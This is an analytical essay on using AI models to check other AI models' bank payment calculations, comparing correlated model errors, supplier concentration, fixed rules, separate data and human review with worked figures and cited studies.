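The leaderboard models are old, so results for recent ones matter more to a bank choosing a checker today. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

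Those figures give a rough idea of how well one leading model would check another. If both err on 8 percent of comparisons and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong on about 60 percent of the comparisons the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be 8 percent.

Adding a third or fourth leading model would not solve the problem. By the measure Hossain and colleagues use, the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Changing the supplier also made little difference. Across all six leading models, error correlations averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

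Bradley's faulty questions are a reason for some caution here. When models are right 92 percent of the time, mistakes in the reference labels could account for a noticeable part of the remaining 8 percent, and good models would all be marked wrong on those questions. Deciding which of two responses is better is also less clear-cut than calculating interest. The 60 percent is best used as a reason not to assume that models err independently, rather than as an estimate for loan payments, where the rate could be much lower.

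Forecasting is a useful test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model gave probabilities for 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and this barely changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

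*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the main judge, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a second stage helped more when the two made less similar errors, with gains of 10 percentage points where their errors were least similar and 3 points where they were most similar. The researchers call this an observation rather than a law because they compared only six arrangements.

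Lu and colleagues found that checking by a model from another family often helped more than checking by one from the same family. This is compatible with the less encouraging findings on model diversity, because a different model can be a clearly better checker than the maker's own model and still be far from independent of it. A bank that has decided to use an AI checker would usually do better with one from another family, but it shouldn't multiply the two models' error rates as if their errors were unrelated.

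### Hidden kinship and concentrated suppliers

Two models can be closely related without the bank knowing. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22 percent of the total. The models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of these, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

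Such a resemblance could arise because one company builds its product on another's model, or because both train on much the same data. It could also come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If the original model makes the 91-day mistake, the new model may learn it from those outputs, and a bank that uses both would then get the same mistake from two suppliers. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but a developer could still have trained on a rival's outputs.

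A bank can ask its vendors which foundation model they use, whether they trained on another model's outputs, and whether they will give notice before changing models. Vendors may refuse to answer or may not know their model's full history. The bank can also test whether the two models are related by running both on old orders and comparing the amounts they get wrong. If both repeatedly produce the same odd figure, such as $1,820,000, it matters little whether the cause is a licence, distillation or coincidence.

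The FSB's June draft lists supplier concentration among the risks of using outside AI providers. If many banks pair the same two leading models, a forged notice that gets past both models at one bank will probably get past them at the others. No bank can see this in its own tests, and each might believe its control is diverse.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates the effect. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With random rankings, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were no doubt unsuitable, so the difference isn't all due to shared errors. Considerably more applicants got no interview when every firm used the same model. When firms used different models, it made little difference whether the models came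 from one company or several.

### The price of a weaker but different checker

If the best models make similar mistakes, a bank could choose a less capable checker that makes different ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and small open models, which anyone can download. But the small models were right on 66 percent of comparisons. The table shows what those figures imply if the maker is a leading model with an 8 percent error rate.

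| Checker | Wrong on 100 choices the maker got wrong | Wrong on 100 choices the maker got right |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | About 60 | About 4 |
| A small open model | About 45 | About 33 |

The small model catches more of the maker's errors, but it would also reject a third of the maker's correct work. Majority votes showed the same trade-off. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the independent information, but the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a vote among only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

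Whether a weaker checker is worth the extra false alarms depends on the size of the errors it stops. Suppose a bank has 100,000 orders a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. A strong checker passes 300 of the wrong orders and rejects 0.5 percent of the correct ones, while a weaker one passes 200 and rejects 5 percent. The weaker checker causes 4,455 more false alarms. At ten minutes each, these take employees about 740 hours, or a little over seven hours for each additional error stopped. That time is well spent if a typical error costs $75,000, but not if it costs $50. The benefit also depends on employees still examining the 4,000th false alarm properly, which is doubtful.

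A bank may not have to give up quality to get some diversity. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to tell from models' ordinary writing which ones would fail together. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file compressor, which can store two texts in less space together than separately if they share patterns. They corrected for which characters each model used, so that the result reflected the order of the characters.

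They then compared this distance with shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, some of which required a number instead of a multiple-choice answer. On a scale where zero is the level expected by chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost none of the variation in shared errors. The association between distance and shared errors was modest after adjusting for the models' accuracy, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

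Because this method needs no information from the vendors, a bank could use it to shortlist checkers and to identify models with undisclosed links to each other. Even the most different pairs of models shared more errors than chance would produce, so the bank would still have to test the shortlisted models on the maker's mistakes.

### Other sources of difference

The FSB's draft recommends benchmarking, or comparing a model's output with that of another model or system. It considers this most helpful when the alternative "takes a different perspective, such as using different data sources or methodologies". The FSB recommended benchmarking for evaluating AI performance, not as a form of approval, but its reasoning also applies to a four-eyes control. Under that reasoning, using a model from a different supplier does not in itself provide a different perspective.

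The table applies this to errors from the running example. "Recalculation" means the maker's own model works out the interest again from the contract, without access to the maker's figure or notes. "Separate data" means the checker gets facts from a source the maker did not use.

| Error | Different model, same documents | Recalculation | Separate data | Fixed rule | Employee who can ask questions |
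|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million of principal included | Very likely caught | Very likely caught | Caught if the source shows what is due | Caught by a $2 million limit | Usually caught |
| Maker's note falsely claims a margin check | Caught if the checker opens the contract | Caught | Not caught by this alone | Caught if the rule tests the margin | Caught if the employee opens the contract |
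| 91 days instead of 90 | Caught if the checker learned the right convention | Missed | Caught if the fund states the amount it expects | Caught | Caught if the employee knows the convention |
| Cash wrongly subtracted from debt | Caught if the checker reads the clause differently | Probably missed | Caught if the fund states the amount it expects | Caught only if somebody entered the right definition | Caught if the employee asks the parties |
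| Amendment missing from the document store | Missed | Missed | Caught if the contract comes from the fund or the borrower | Caught only if the loan system has the new margin | Caught if the employee remembers it or asks |
| Forged notice with a thief's account | Probably missed | Probably missed | Caught by the account on file | Caught by the account on file | Caught by a call to a known number |

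When the fault lies in the documents, as with the missing amendment, separate data can help more than a different model, but it is hard to make sure the data really is separate. Even a loan system outside the document store will repeat the mistake if an employee filled in its margin from the same incomplete contract. The fund's own statement of the interest it expects is better evidence of the amount, but it is useless for checking the account number if both arrive in the same forged email.

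Recalculation is the cheapest of these measures because it needs no new supplier or data, but it has little effect on errors the model makes every time.

A fixed rule avoids the risks of having a model interpret the notice. If other controls cannot reduce the risks of a hard-to-explain AI system to an acceptable level, the FSB's draft suggests considering a more explainable or non-AI system "even if performance is inferior". The draft describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model, including on stability, and kept the existing model for the time being.

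A rule tests only what somebody thought to test. The people who write it can share the maker's assumption, as Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes about geometry. A rule also cannot interpret an unusual margin clause. For a long loan, the bank can have a lawyer and a loan officer turn the clause into a formula when the parties sign the contract. A ten-year loan has 40 quarterly payments, so they can read the clause carefully once instead of someone reading it in a hurry for each payment. But an error in the formula would affect all 40 payments, and someone has to revise the formula whenever the parties amend the contract.

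A person works differently from a model and can look beyond the file. Much of that difference disappears if the person asks an AI assistant to check the contract and the assistant runs on the same model as the maker. The payment record would then show a human checker, although the same model had in effect done both jobs. A bank that relies on this difference therefore has to control which tools the person uses, or at least have them calculate the interest before they use the assistant.

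If a bank sends an employee only the orders on which two models disagree, the employee won't see the mistakes that both models make. In the example with 1,000 wrong orders, the employee would see 700 of them, but none of the 300 on which the models made the same mistake. The bank could also send the employee a random 1 percent of the orders on which the models agree. This would add about 1,000 reviews a year, with roughly a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 300. It would stop very few wrong payments directly, but it could alert the bank to a mistake both models make.

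### Combining the sources

These measures work best together because they remove different errors. Suppose 500 of an AI maker's 1,000 wrong orders come from misreading a clause or convention, 300 from missing amendments, 150 from false or outdated account numbers in notices, and 50 from slips. Assume that a checker using the same model repeats 80 percent of the misreadings, that one using a different model repeats 30 percent, and that every arrangement catches the slips.

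| Arrangement | Misreadings passed | Missing amendments passed | Wrong accounts passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same documents | 400 | 300 | 150 | 850 |
| Different model, same documents | 150 | 300 | 150 | 600 |
| Same model, complete contracts, account rule | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Different model, complete contracts, account rule | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

With this mix of errors, better documents and one simple rule achieve more than a second supplier. If 900 of the errors were misreadings, the second supplier would achieve more, so the bank has to know what causes its maker's errors before it decides what to buy.

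An employee could then examine the orders that both models approve. If the employee missed 20 percent of wrong orders regardless of type, 30 of the remaining 150 wrong orders would pass. The true number would probably be higher, because a clause that misleads two models may well be hard for people too.
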